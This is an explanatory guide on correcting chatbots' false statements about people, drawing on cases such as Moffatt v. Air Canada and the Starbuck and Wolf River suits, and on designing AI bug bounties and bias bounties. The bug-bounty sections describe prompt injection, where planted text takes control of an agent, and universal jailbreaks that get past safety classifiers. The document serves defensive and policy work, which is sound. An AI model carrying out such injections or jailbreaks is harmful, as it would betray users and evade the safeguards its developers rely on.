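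It is also hard to tell whether a correction has worked, because a chatbot's answers vary randomly. A tester needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects 5% of answers. The error may also return when the vendor updates the model, and a filter built around the old model's wording may miss it.

Some false statements come from a source that someone can correct, such as the old leaflet behind the wrong deadline in the hypothetical benefits agency example. But according to Wolf River, none of the pages Google cited reported a lawsuit against the company, so editing them would not have helped. Staff should check which documents the chatbot retrieved before they choose a remedy.

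### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Where it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block a name or topic | A serious false claim that has to stop today | Users lose true answers too, and the block affects everyone with the same name |
| Filter outputs, using a second program to check each answer | An error that appears in many wordings | Every answer takes longer and costs more, and the filter makes mistakes of its own |
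| Correct a search source | The chatbot retrieved a wrong or outdated document | Little money, but someone else may own the page, and the model can still misread a correct one |
| Change the chatbot's instructions | The organisation knows the right answer | The model may not always follow them, and a long list of corrections is hard to maintain |
| Retrain the model | Many related errors | It is slow and expensive, only someone with access to the model can do it, and other answers may change |
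| Compensate the person | Someone has already lost money or an opportunity | The payment and the staff time to assess it, with no effect on the next answer |

The first five remedies protect people who ask the chatbot later. Only compensation helps someone who has already acted on a false answer, so an organisation will often need to combine compensation with one of the others.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

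In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and fixed the problem. Users found several other names that caused the same error, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor.

Hood and Turley had both complained publicly about false statements by ChatGPT. It had claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery that he had in fact helped to expose. He demanded a correction and threatened to sue in 2023, but later dropped the case. Turley had objected to an invented accusation of sexual harassment. OpenAI did not explain each block, but these complaints are the most likely reason.

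A block like this can stop a damaging story quickly, but it doesn't help other people if the model invents similar stories about them. It also harms people who share the name. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood could not have used ChatGPT to write a class list. Anyone could also have interrupted the chatbot by putting a blocked name in a document it was reading. The names reportedly still worked through OpenAI's developer interface, which suggests that the company had added a filter to ChatGPT without changing the model.

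### Does hiding a false statement count as correcting it?

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people rights to have it corrected or erased. The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rights in two complaints against OpenAI.

The first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a wrong birthday that ChatGPT gave for noyb's founder (IAPP, 2024). OpenAI had refused a request to correct or erase the date. It said it could block answers containing his name, but only by hiding everything else about him too. noyb asked Austria's data protection authority to investigate, order OpenAI to comply and impose a fine, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*.

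The second complaint was about a far more serious falsehood. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. The number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were correct, which made the story more believable. In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, and to fine the company.

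By then OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to search the web for information about people, and it no longer repeated the story. That change applied to all users, so it probably prevented some false stories about others too. noyb objected that the false data might still be inside the model. According to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Ireland's regulator had taken over the Norwegian complaint by October 2026. There is no known public decision on either complaint.

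OpenAI has told people in its privacy policy that it may be unable to correct every error, and has offered to remove their details from ChatGPT's answers instead. Regulators disagree about whether that is enough:

- A taskforce of EU data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that technical impossibility does not excuse a company from the accuracy rules.
- Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued the same year that a language model stores no personal data, so people's rights apply to what the chatbot produces and not to the model itself.
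- The EU's authorities jointly declined to adopt that as a general rule in December 2024. In their view, the answer depends on how easily someone could extract personal data from the particular model.
- France's regulator, CNIL, took a middle position in 2025. Developers should retrain a model where that is proportionate and may otherwise rely on effective filters. CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal details to a blacklist of people who have complained.

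Jansen asks whether an invented statement counts as personal data at all, and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen would look factual to most readers because it included real children and a real town.

Blocking is a reasonable way to meet a request for erasure if nobody can bypass the filter, but that is hard to prove, and a company that publishes its model can't make others keep the filter. Blocking works poorly for correction, because someone whose birthday is wrong wants the right one to appear. But retraining isn't obviously better in a case like Holmen's, because the murder story was probably never in the training data, so there may be no record to remove.

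### Suing over a false statement

People can also sue for defamation, but lawsuits are slow and mainly offer money. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. He sought damages and had not first asked OpenAI for a correction. A Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim, as PPC Land reports. The ruling did not require OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

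Wolf River has stronger evidence of harm. It lists $388,000 in contracts that customers cancelled, some after reading the false summaries, and seeks at least $110 million. Google said it "acted quickly to fix it" when it learned of the problem. Yet in November 2025, 14 months after Wolf River's staff first saw the claim, PPC Land found that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced it. Google may have corrected some searches and missed others. The latest known step in the case came in January 2026, when a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

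The activist Robby Starbuck has sued two companies, including Meta, whose chatbot had falsely placed him at the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. After he sued, a Meta executive apologised and admitted that an earlier fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. The two sides settled in August 2025, and Meta hired Starbuck to advise it on its AI. His advice could help other people, but no public evidence links it to a particular correction.

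His case against Google is about what happened after he complained. In December 2023 he publicly asked Google to retract and correct false statements by its chatbot Bard. By his account, an employee contacted him the same day, but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent Google's lawyers two written notices in the summer of 2025. His legal complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI made over the next nine weeks, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Bard's earlier statements were about other things, such as a supposed link to a white supremacist, so correcting only those would not have prevented the later ones.

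In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the defamation case *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). A public figure such as Starbuck has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Adams reasoned that Starbuck's notices might help prove this if they reached the right staff and those staff did nothing. The court has not yet tested Starbuck's allegations.

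In a German case, complaining to the company also failed to stop false statements. Google's AI summaries had wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams. After the publishers sent a formal legal warning, another search returned a similar answer, according to PPC Land. A Munich court then ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. The order protects only those two companies, and Google said it would appeal.

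The courts also differed over warnings that AI can be wrong. The Georgia court counted OpenAI's warnings in the company's favour, while Adams left the question until there is evidence of what users saw. In Munich, Connor reports, the judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. An organisation would be unwise to rely on a warning under the chat box. A complaint that reaches its legal department should also reach someone who can change the system.

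### Air Canada and the cost of a wrong answer

The case closest to the benefits agency's is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

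Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay. At the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, and that he could have found the right rule through a link in the answer. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

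The tribunal's order covered only Moffatt. Although an Air Canada employee had confirmed the fault, nothing public shows that the airline looked for other passengers who had received the same answer. Most of them would have had little reason to sue over a few hundred dollars, even if they knew they could.

The decision does not bind other courts, and public bodies may face different rules. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy welder lost six months of disability benefits after following wrong advice from government staff. The Supreme Court held that bad advice could not entitle him to federal money that the law did not allow. Before its chatbot gives wrong advice, a benefits agency should therefore find out what its rules let it do for misled claimants.

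### What to do about a wrong deadline

Suppose the agency confirms that its chatbot has been telling claimants they have 60 days to appeal, and that the old leaflet had been among the chatbot's documents for eight weeks. The figures below are invented.

1. **Stop the wrong answer the same day.** Staff save the reported conversation and set the chatbot to answer every question about appeal deadlines with a fixed text: "You have 30 days from the date printed on your letter." Blocking the topic would leave claimants without an answer they urgently need.
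2. **Remove the cause.** They withdraw the leaflet and search the other documents for the same mistake. If the chatbot had misread a correct document, they would keep the fixed text in place.
3. **Check the correction.** They ask about the deadline at least 59 times, in varied wordings and in every language the chatbot offers. A language that only a few claimants use needs its own set of questions.
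4. **Find the people who saw it.** The chatbot held 24,000 conversations in those eight weeks. Staff pick out the 1,500 that mention appeals or deadlines, and find that 180 gave the wrong answer. They also read a random sample of the rest to see what the search missed. Only 110 of the 180 people left contact details, and some may have passed the answer on to a relative.
5. **Write to everyone who might have relied on it.** That means everyone whose 30 days overlapped with the eight weeks, including people refused up to 30 days before the leaflet went in. If the agency refuses one claim in four, it has to send about 1,200 letters. It should also tell advice charities.
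6. **Make good the loss.** Each letter gives the claimant a fresh 30 days to appeal, and staff reopen any appeal they rejected as late during the period. Nobody needs a screenshot to qualify. If an appeal succeeds, the agency pays the missed support and any charges for late rent that followed from the delay. Where the law doesn't allow a late appeal, the agency should use whatever power it has to reconsider the decision itself or pay compensation.
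7. **Store a test.** The test contains the original question and about 20 rewordings, and an answer passes only if it gives 30 days and counts them from the date on the letter. Staff run it several times after every change to the model, instructions or documents. They add a question to which "60 days" is the right answer, such as the time limit for replacing a lost payment card, in case the correction has made the chatbot say 30 to everything.

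## Running a bug bounty for an AI system

A claimant who reports a wrong deadline has usually found it by accident. Other flaws are found only when someone with the right skills looks for them, and a bug bounty pays outsiders to look. Google has run one since 2010 and paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, researchers found 14 flaws within 24 hours (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*).

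Bug bounties for AI systems grew out of conventional software security, and their rules only partly suit AI. By July 2024, OpenAI excluded nearly everything the model wrote from its programme and warned researchers in capital letters not to skim that part of the rules.

### Why model behaviour fits security rules badly

Flaws in a model's behaviour are often hard to confirm quickly or fix permanently, and people may disagree about how serious they are. By contrast, if anyone could open another claimant's file by changing a number in a web address, staff could confirm the flaw in a minute, an engineer could fix it permanently, and it would clearly be serious.

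Bug reports about AI systems are hard to confirm because a model's answers vary. Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a fault even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models can respond differently, and later tuning can make a fault disappear and return. When staff can't reproduce a fault, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the fault "just happens about once every hundred times".

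A single patch often can't fix a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, because the number of possible jailbreaks may be unlimited and blocking one leaves the rest. This also complicates the usual rule that only the first person to report a bug gets paid, because it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same bug. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish a security loophole, which needs a fix, from a risk of abuse, which often comes with a feature the company wants to keep.

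Finally, companies have no agreed scale for how severe such a flaw is. Most jailbreaks affect only the session of the person who typed them, so the harm to anyone else is difficult to judge. Andrew Paverd, a Microsoft researcher, told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that any bounty first needs a clear definition of a bug. Microsoft extended its own severity scale to cover AI, but other companies don't have to use it. The usual public records don't help much either. OpenAI (2025) assigns numbers in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security holes, to some flaws in software it distributes, but not to jailbreaks or hallucinations.

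### What the main programmes cover and pay

OpenAI now has three bug bounties. Its security bounty covers conventional security flaws in products such as ChatGPT. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security flaws, mainly harmful actions by agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker takes control of an agent by planting text where the agent will read it. The safety bounty does not cover jailbreaks.

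The third bounty pays for jailbreaks, but only in biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this private programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a similar jailbreak, in which researchers must get past Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens for dangerous content, and obtain detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025.

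Google launched a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. A prompt injection that changes a victim's account or leaks their data can earn a reward, but one that only makes a model write something it shouldn't cannot. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection among the exclusions, but this applies only to the second kind. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistants follows a similar principle.

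| Programme | What it mainly pays for | Entry | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security holes in its products | Public | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Public | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | By application | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks in biology | By application | $35,000 |
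| Google, AI | Attacks on a user's account or data, and theft of a model | Public | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws that affect someone besides the attacker | Public | $30,000 |

The figure for OpenAI's safety bounty comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, Google's bonus figure from Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, and Microsoft's figure from Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities*. In a July 2025 comparison of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found no bounty for universal jailbreaks at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. It also reported that Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security.

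Typical payments are far below these maximums. By spring 2026, OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws. Its average payment over the previous three months was $590.95, although its top reward was already $100,000 (Quinn, *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*). OpenAI raised its rates in November, when the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). A critical flaw in a core product now earns a base reward of up to $30,000, and only exceptional flaws can earn $100,000 before bonuses.

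The average reward per report can vary widely, even within one company. In the first year of rewards for generative AI, Google received over 140 reports, acted on about one in six and paid out more than $50,000, about $360 per report received. At an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, researchers filed just over 70 reports and earned more than $400,000, about 16 times as much per report. Google may have invited better researchers, set richer targets or paid more generously at the event, but the totals aren't enough to tell which. By the end of 2025, its AI-related rewards had reached $890,000. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* attributes $350,000 of this to the dedicated programme, whereas SecurityWeek attributes all of it.

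Kara Sprague, chief executive of HackerOne, which runs bounties for others, gave figures for the wider market in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026). She said that payments to researchers rose 26% year on year in the first half of 2026. The number of programmes that cover AI systems doubled in two years, and valid reports about AI rose 222%. Sprague gave no starting numbers, and HackerOne profits when bounties grow. However, she also expects routine findings to earn less as automated tools get better at them, a forecast that does not obviously help HackerOne attract researchers.

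### Choosing what to cover and whom to admit

An organisation that wants its own bounty should begin by listing the systems it covers and the consequences it will pay for. The invented benefits agency could cover its chatbot and pay for flaws that show one claimant's details to another, or let an outsider change what the chatbot tells other people. Microsoft typically pays nothing for prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, which is a useful test for other bounties.

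That test fails for dangerous knowledge, because someone who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon has so far affected only their own session. This is one reason to run separate biology programmes. A chatbot that answers questions about housing support has less need of one.

A wrong appeal deadline would fall outside the agency's bounty. Claimants should report it with the form beside the answer, though such a form works only if somebody reads the feedback. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that Google sends complaints about content to its in-product feedback tool because the tool records the context and model version that staff need to diagnose the problem.

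Outsiders can't reach the scoring model, so to include it in the bounty, the agency would have to build a separate copy filled with invented claims. The bounty rules should forbid tests on real claims. They should also forbid tricking staff into revealing passwords or flooding the website with traffic, since either could delay somebody's payment.

Whether to open a bounty to everyone or only to invited participants depends largely on how many reports the staff can handle. Anthropic says it limited entry to its program so that it could respond promptly (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026).

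Inviting only people with a track record may exclude the person who would find the worst flaw. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a week-long open challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with a model protected by the classifiers. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000, but only one used a truly universal jailbreak. Because so few participants succeeded, a short list of invited experts could easily have left out the winners.

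The agency should start smaller than any of these companies did. It can publish a security contact and a safe harbour without offering money, then pay ten invited researchers to test the chatbot for a month. If they find serious flaws faster than staff can repair them, opening the bounty to the public would only add to the backlog.

### How much proof to ask for

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a prompt injection or data leak to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't set this threshold for the other flaws the programme covers.

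Read strictly, the rule excludes a flaw that appears in 1% of attempts. But if a million uses of the product meet the conditions that trigger the flaw, it causes 10,000 failures. An attacker who can keep trying has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts and a 95% chance in 300, by the formula used for usability tests.

A threshold is also difficult to apply near the line. Suppose a researcher makes ten attempts and succeeds in five. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 24% and 76%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even 50 successes in 100 attempts leave a range of about 40% to 60%. The table shows what would happen if a programme accepted any flaw that appeared at least five times in ten attempts:

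| True rate | Failures in a million exposed uses | Chance of passing a five-in-ten test | Attempts staff need for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600,000 | 83% | 4 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 62% | 5 |
| 40% | 400,000 | 37% | 6 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.2% | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | Almost none | 299 |

A flaw with a true rate of 40% would pass more than a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail about one time in six. Researchers can also improve their odds by running several batches of ten attempts and submitting the best. A flaw with a true rate of 30% has a 15% chance of passing in a single batch, but an 80% chance of passing in at least one of ten batches. Staff should therefore make their own attempts rather than rely on the reporter's count.

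The last column provides the best argument for a high threshold. Confirming a rare flaw takes hundreds of attempts, compared with a handful for a common one, and engineers need to be able to reproduce a fault to know whether a repair worked. The argument is weaker now that a person no longer has to type each attempt. A script can make 300 attempts while staff do other work, though someone still has to check that the method used to judge the results can recognise a failure.

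For the agency, a better rule is to ask for the exact input, the number of attempts and the number of successes, with no fixed minimum. Staff then rerun the input and estimate the harm by multiplying how often the fault appears, how many people are exposed to it and how badly each failure hurts someone. A fault that appears 1% of the time and could arise in any of the chatbot's 156,000 conversations a year would produce about 1,560 failures a year. One confirmed case is enough if the fault exposes claimants' files.

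### Setting the rewards

A published reward table tells researchers what the organisation cares about. Microsoft sets its Copilot rewards by both the severity of the flaw and the quality of the report. These are its rewards for flaws that let someone infer protected information:

| Quality of report | Critical | Important | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
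| Medium | $5,000 | $2,500 | $500 | $0 |
| Low | $2,000 | $1,250 | $250 | $0 |

Microsoft pays twice as much for an excellent report of an important flaw as for a poor report of a critical one. It can do this because it hears from many professionals. An agency that expects reports from students and charity volunteers should put more weight on severity, or it may discourage people who have found a critical flaw but can't explain how it works.

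Google also varies its rewards by product. Reporting an attack that alters a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in flagship products such as Search, and up to $15,000 in a lower tier. OpenAI multiplies rewards for high-quality reports and pays larger bonuses to loyal researchers. In May, Google also changed its Android and Chrome rewards to favour quality and real-world effect over volume (ThaiCERT, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, 2026).

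With invented figures, the agency's table might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An outsider can read other claimants' files | $5,000 |
| High | An outsider can alter a document that the chatbot uses for everyone's answers | $2,000 |
| Medium | A link someone sends makes the chatbot mislead the person who opens it | $500 |
| Low | The chatbot reveals harmless technical details | $100 |
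| None | The chatbot is rude after a tester asks it to be | Thanks only |

Disputes are likely with any table, because someone has to decide which row applies. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI promised researchers a detailed explanation when it downgraded a finding. Anthropic grades jailbreaks with an internal rubric and reserves the decision to its "sole criteria and discretion". The agency should give researchers written reasons and let them ask a second person to review the decision, much as it does for claimants.

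Raising rewards creates a smaller problem, since people who reported a flaw the week before may feel cheated. In November, OpenAI applied its new reward ranges to reports still awaiting a decision and paid the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. Researchers who expect this have less reason to delay reporting a flaw in the hope of a higher reward.

### Safe harbour, confidentiality and publication

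Researchers who probe a system without permission may face a lawsuit or a ban. A safe harbour reduces that risk by setting out what they may do. Under the 2024 rules for OpenAI's security bounty, researchers had to use only their own accounts and avoid disrupting the service. If they came across someone else's data, they had to stop, report it immediately and delete every copy. They lost the safe harbour's protection if they threatened the company.

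OpenAI extended the same protection to research on model behaviour, although it would not normally pay for it. This is worth copying. An organisation may have good reasons not to buy a certain kind of report, but those are seldom reasons to sue the person who sends it. The agency's version could read:

> If you follow these rules, we will not sue you, report you to the police or block you from our services because of your testing. Taking part will not affect any benefit claim. If you see another person's details, stop, tell us the same day and delete your copies. If you are unsure whether a test is allowed, ask us first.

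The agency can make this promise only for itself. The chatbot's vendor could still ban a researcher for breaking its terms, and a prosecutor could interpret the law differently. Before opening the bounty, the agency therefore needs the vendor's written agreement to the tests, and it should tell researchers which risks remain.

Companies differ most over what they let researchers disclose. Anthropic requires a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has already dealt with. Anthropic may publish the data they submit. OpenAI's biology programme also requires a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's 2024 security rules were looser. Researchers had to wait for permission to disclose their findings, but OpenAI aimed to give it within 90 days of receiving a report.

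As Brown and Jaycox describe the policy, Google asks researchers for reasonable notice and pays only if they allow time to repair the flaw, but it doesn't try to control what they publish after that.

Companies have a good reason to keep biology jailbreaks secret, because a published jailbreak could help someone misuse the model before the company has fixed it, and might work on other companies' models too. But permanent secrecy prevents those other companies from learning about the weakness, and outsiders can't check that anyone has fixed it. A company can withhold the technique and still publish the date, the severity, the time taken to respond and the reward.

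The benefits agency has no comparable reason to keep flaws secret indefinitely. It could publish a summary of each repaired flaw and ask researchers to wait 90 days before publishing their own accounts, without claimants' details. If a repair needs longer, it should explain why and agree a new date. Once a year it should also publish how many reports it received, how many it accepted, why it rejected the others, how long it took and what it paid. Without these figures, researchers can't estimate what a weekend spent testing the chatbot is likely to earn them.

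### Who pays

The organisation that can repair a flaw should normally pay the bounty for it. The agency should therefore pay for flaws in the chatbot's instructions, its documents and its links to claimants' files, and the vendor should pay for flaws in the underlying language model. The vendor's bounty may exclude model flaws, so the contract should settle in advance who pays in that case. Otherwise a researcher could go unpaid because each organisation thinks the other is responsible. The contract should also oblige the vendor to accept reports that the agency passes on.

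Checking and answering reports may cost more than the rewards, and an agency that has budgeted only for rewards isn't ready to open a bounty. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency receives 90 reports in a year and accepts 15, close to Google's one in six. It pays $11,800 in total for one critical flaw, two high, four medium and eight low. If each of the 90 reports takes four hours to check and answer, the staff spend 360 hours, or nine working weeks. At $50 an hour, that costs $18,000, excluding repairs and any fee for a company such as HackerOne to run the programme.

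### The case against narrow bounties, and the case for them

In June 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, criticised existing programmes as too narrow and unambitious. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six flaws, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post calls the 50% threshold far too high, because a single success can do serious damage. It also objects to the private programmes' non-disclosure agreements and entry requirements, and to OpenAI's silence about which reports it accepts and why.

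Two of the post's points are weaker than they look. It dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so the six awards probably represent about three months' work. Two of those awards, averaging $500, came in the first few days. The post also treats the 50% rule as applying to every submission, although it quotes programme rules that accept high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that they weren't flukes. This exception leaves room for some rare flaws, but a researcher can't know in advance how much.

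The strongest complaint is about secrecy. Six awards might mean that OpenAI's products are robust, which is the most likely explanation according to the post. They might also mean that few people had heard of the programme, or that OpenAI rejected reports it should have paid for. Six awards from 12 reports would suggest something very different from six awards from 6,000. Without revealing any techniques, OpenAI could help readers distinguish between these explanations by publishing the number of reports it received and its reasons for rejecting some.

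The case for a narrow scope is that a company running a bounty promises to reward valid reports and usually to repair the flaws. If it paid for every way of making a model misbehave, it might owe money for any number of similar reports without repairing anything, and its staff would have less time for a report about an exposed file. Brown and Jaycox also mention that Google planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other excluded flaws, so that the money would fund research into a whole class of flaws instead of one example at a time.

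Biology bug bounties show that a bounty can cover jailbreaks if the company defines success precisely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten of its questions with a single prompt. This kind of target avoids arguments about what counts as a universal jailbreak and makes the cost predictable. However, it requires experts to grade the answers and covers only one kind of harm. A jailbreak that fails on the chosen questions may also still work on others.

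The post's suggestion that companies pay for any substantial harm that isn't plainly the user's fault would be hard to carry out, since almost every borderline case would require a judgement about blame. Its proposals to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, and to let newcomers prove themselves in a test environment, would be much easier. It also recommends that companies study whether their bounties help, because they may make little difference. The published totals count payments, reports and sometimes repairs, but they don't show how many people a repair protected or whether the company's own testers would soon have found the same flaw.

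## Paying outsiders to find bias and social harm

A bias bounty pays people who show that a system treats a group unfairly, for example that the benefits agency's scoring model is unfair to seasonal workers. Most of the bounties described so far would pay nothing for that finding, because there is no attacker, nobody's data leaks, and the model works as its analysts built it.

### Why a security bounty is a poor template

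Unfairness depends much more on context than a security hole does. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 workshop on redesigning bias bounties, held by the group Queer in AI. One team said that some queer people find it affirming to link their identity to a recognised category, but that a clothing site asking for users' gender could reinforce the idea that clothes are gendered. Another participant said that child protection staff may think they are doing good when they remove a child, while the family experiences a grave harm. A single severity scale can't easily accommodate both views.

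The people who know most about a harm may also lack the skills to document it. A seasonal worker knows that her wages vary every year and that the rules allow it, but she probably can't write code to test a model. Three of the workshop's nine teams mentioned this barrier.

Finally, the right response may be to stop using the system. One team wrote that the answer is often "you should not be doing this", which is harder to accept than a suggested improvement. Kulynych, who won the first bias bounty, told The Next Web (2021) that an algorithm that spreads clickbait to maximise engagement doesn't necessarily contain a bug that its owner wants to fix.

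### Twitter's image-cropping contest

From 2018, Twitter used a model to predict which point in a photo people would look at first, and centred the photo's timeline crop there. In September 2020 a white PhD student, Colin Madland, posted that the tool favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Users began running their own tests with photos of people of different races, genders and ages, as Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) recounts.

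Twitter replied on 1 October in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), saying that its earlier tests had shown no racial or gender bias. Those tests put two faces in one image and recorded which one the model chose, 200 times for each pair of groups. The company admitted that it should have published the method, and promised more analysis and less automatic cropping.

The larger study that followed did find differences. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports these departures from an even split:

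| Comparison | Favoured group | Difference from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8% |
| Black and white people | White people | 4% |
| Black and white women | White women | 7% |
| Black and white men | White men | 2% |

The first test may have missed this because it was small. A 4% difference means at most a 54-to-46 split, which 200 trials would detect only about one time in five. The study found no sign of another suspected fault, a tendency to crop to women's bodies. About three images in 100 were cropped somewhere other than the head, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt.

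Twitter concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. In May 2021 it began showing photos of standard proportions in full on phones, though it had not yet stopped using the cropping model altogether. It also released its code.

The contest then ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021. Anyone with a HackerOne account could examine the model for harms that Twitter's study had missed. According to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), the contest was separate from the company's security bounty, whose staff would close any bias report sent there by mistake.

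Each entry needed code that reproduced the harm and a written explanation of why it mattered. Four judges scored the entries using a rubric described in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025). An entry earned base points for the type of harm, with more for harms that arose from ordinary images than for those that needed doctored ones. Denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation earned more than damage to someone's reputation, mental health or finances. The judges then multiplied the points by factors such as severity, the number of users affected and the quality of the evidence. A benefits agency shouldn't copy these weights, because lost money is the main harm it can do.

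| Prize | What the entry showed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The model preferred slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces | $3,500 |
| Second | In group photos, it rarely picked out people with white hair | $1,000 |
| Third | It favoured English over Arabic script in memes | $500 |
| Most innovative | It preferred emojis with lighter skin | $1,000 |
| Most generalisable | Adding a border to an image could prevent cropping | $1,000 |

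More than 30 individuals and teams entered Twitter's bias bounty contest, including a high school student. A member of Twitter's ethics team said that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year", according to Kayser-Bril in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that entrants found harms to groups the company had not studied, such as veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities. The organisers traced many of the biases to the training data, which recorded where people looked in pictures. They say the hardest part of the contest was writing a rubric precise enough to compare entries but broad enough to allow for unexpected harms. Twitter planned to use the rubric in its own risk assessments.

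The contest was a cheap way to find faults, but there is little evidence that it changed the product. Complaints from Madland and others, who received no reward, had prompted the internal study, and Twitter was already removing the cropping tool when the contest began. Kayser-Bril also objects that Twitter opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which outsiders could already test by posting pictures, but kept closed the ones that rank posts and target advertisements.

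His complaint about money is partly right. About 25 entrants got nothing, and the prize fund came to roughly $230 per entry. But he compares the prizes with an average security reward of over $10,000, which is far above OpenAI's average of about $591 in early 2026.

### The contests that followed

Kucenko and colleagues looked for every bias bounty that had offered money to outsiders, and found five:

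| Organiser | What participants worked on | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Its own cropping model | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Building a model to label computer-generated faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age | $16,000 |
| US Defense Department, 2024 | An open-source language model | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Language models belonging to its clients, in private | Varies by client |
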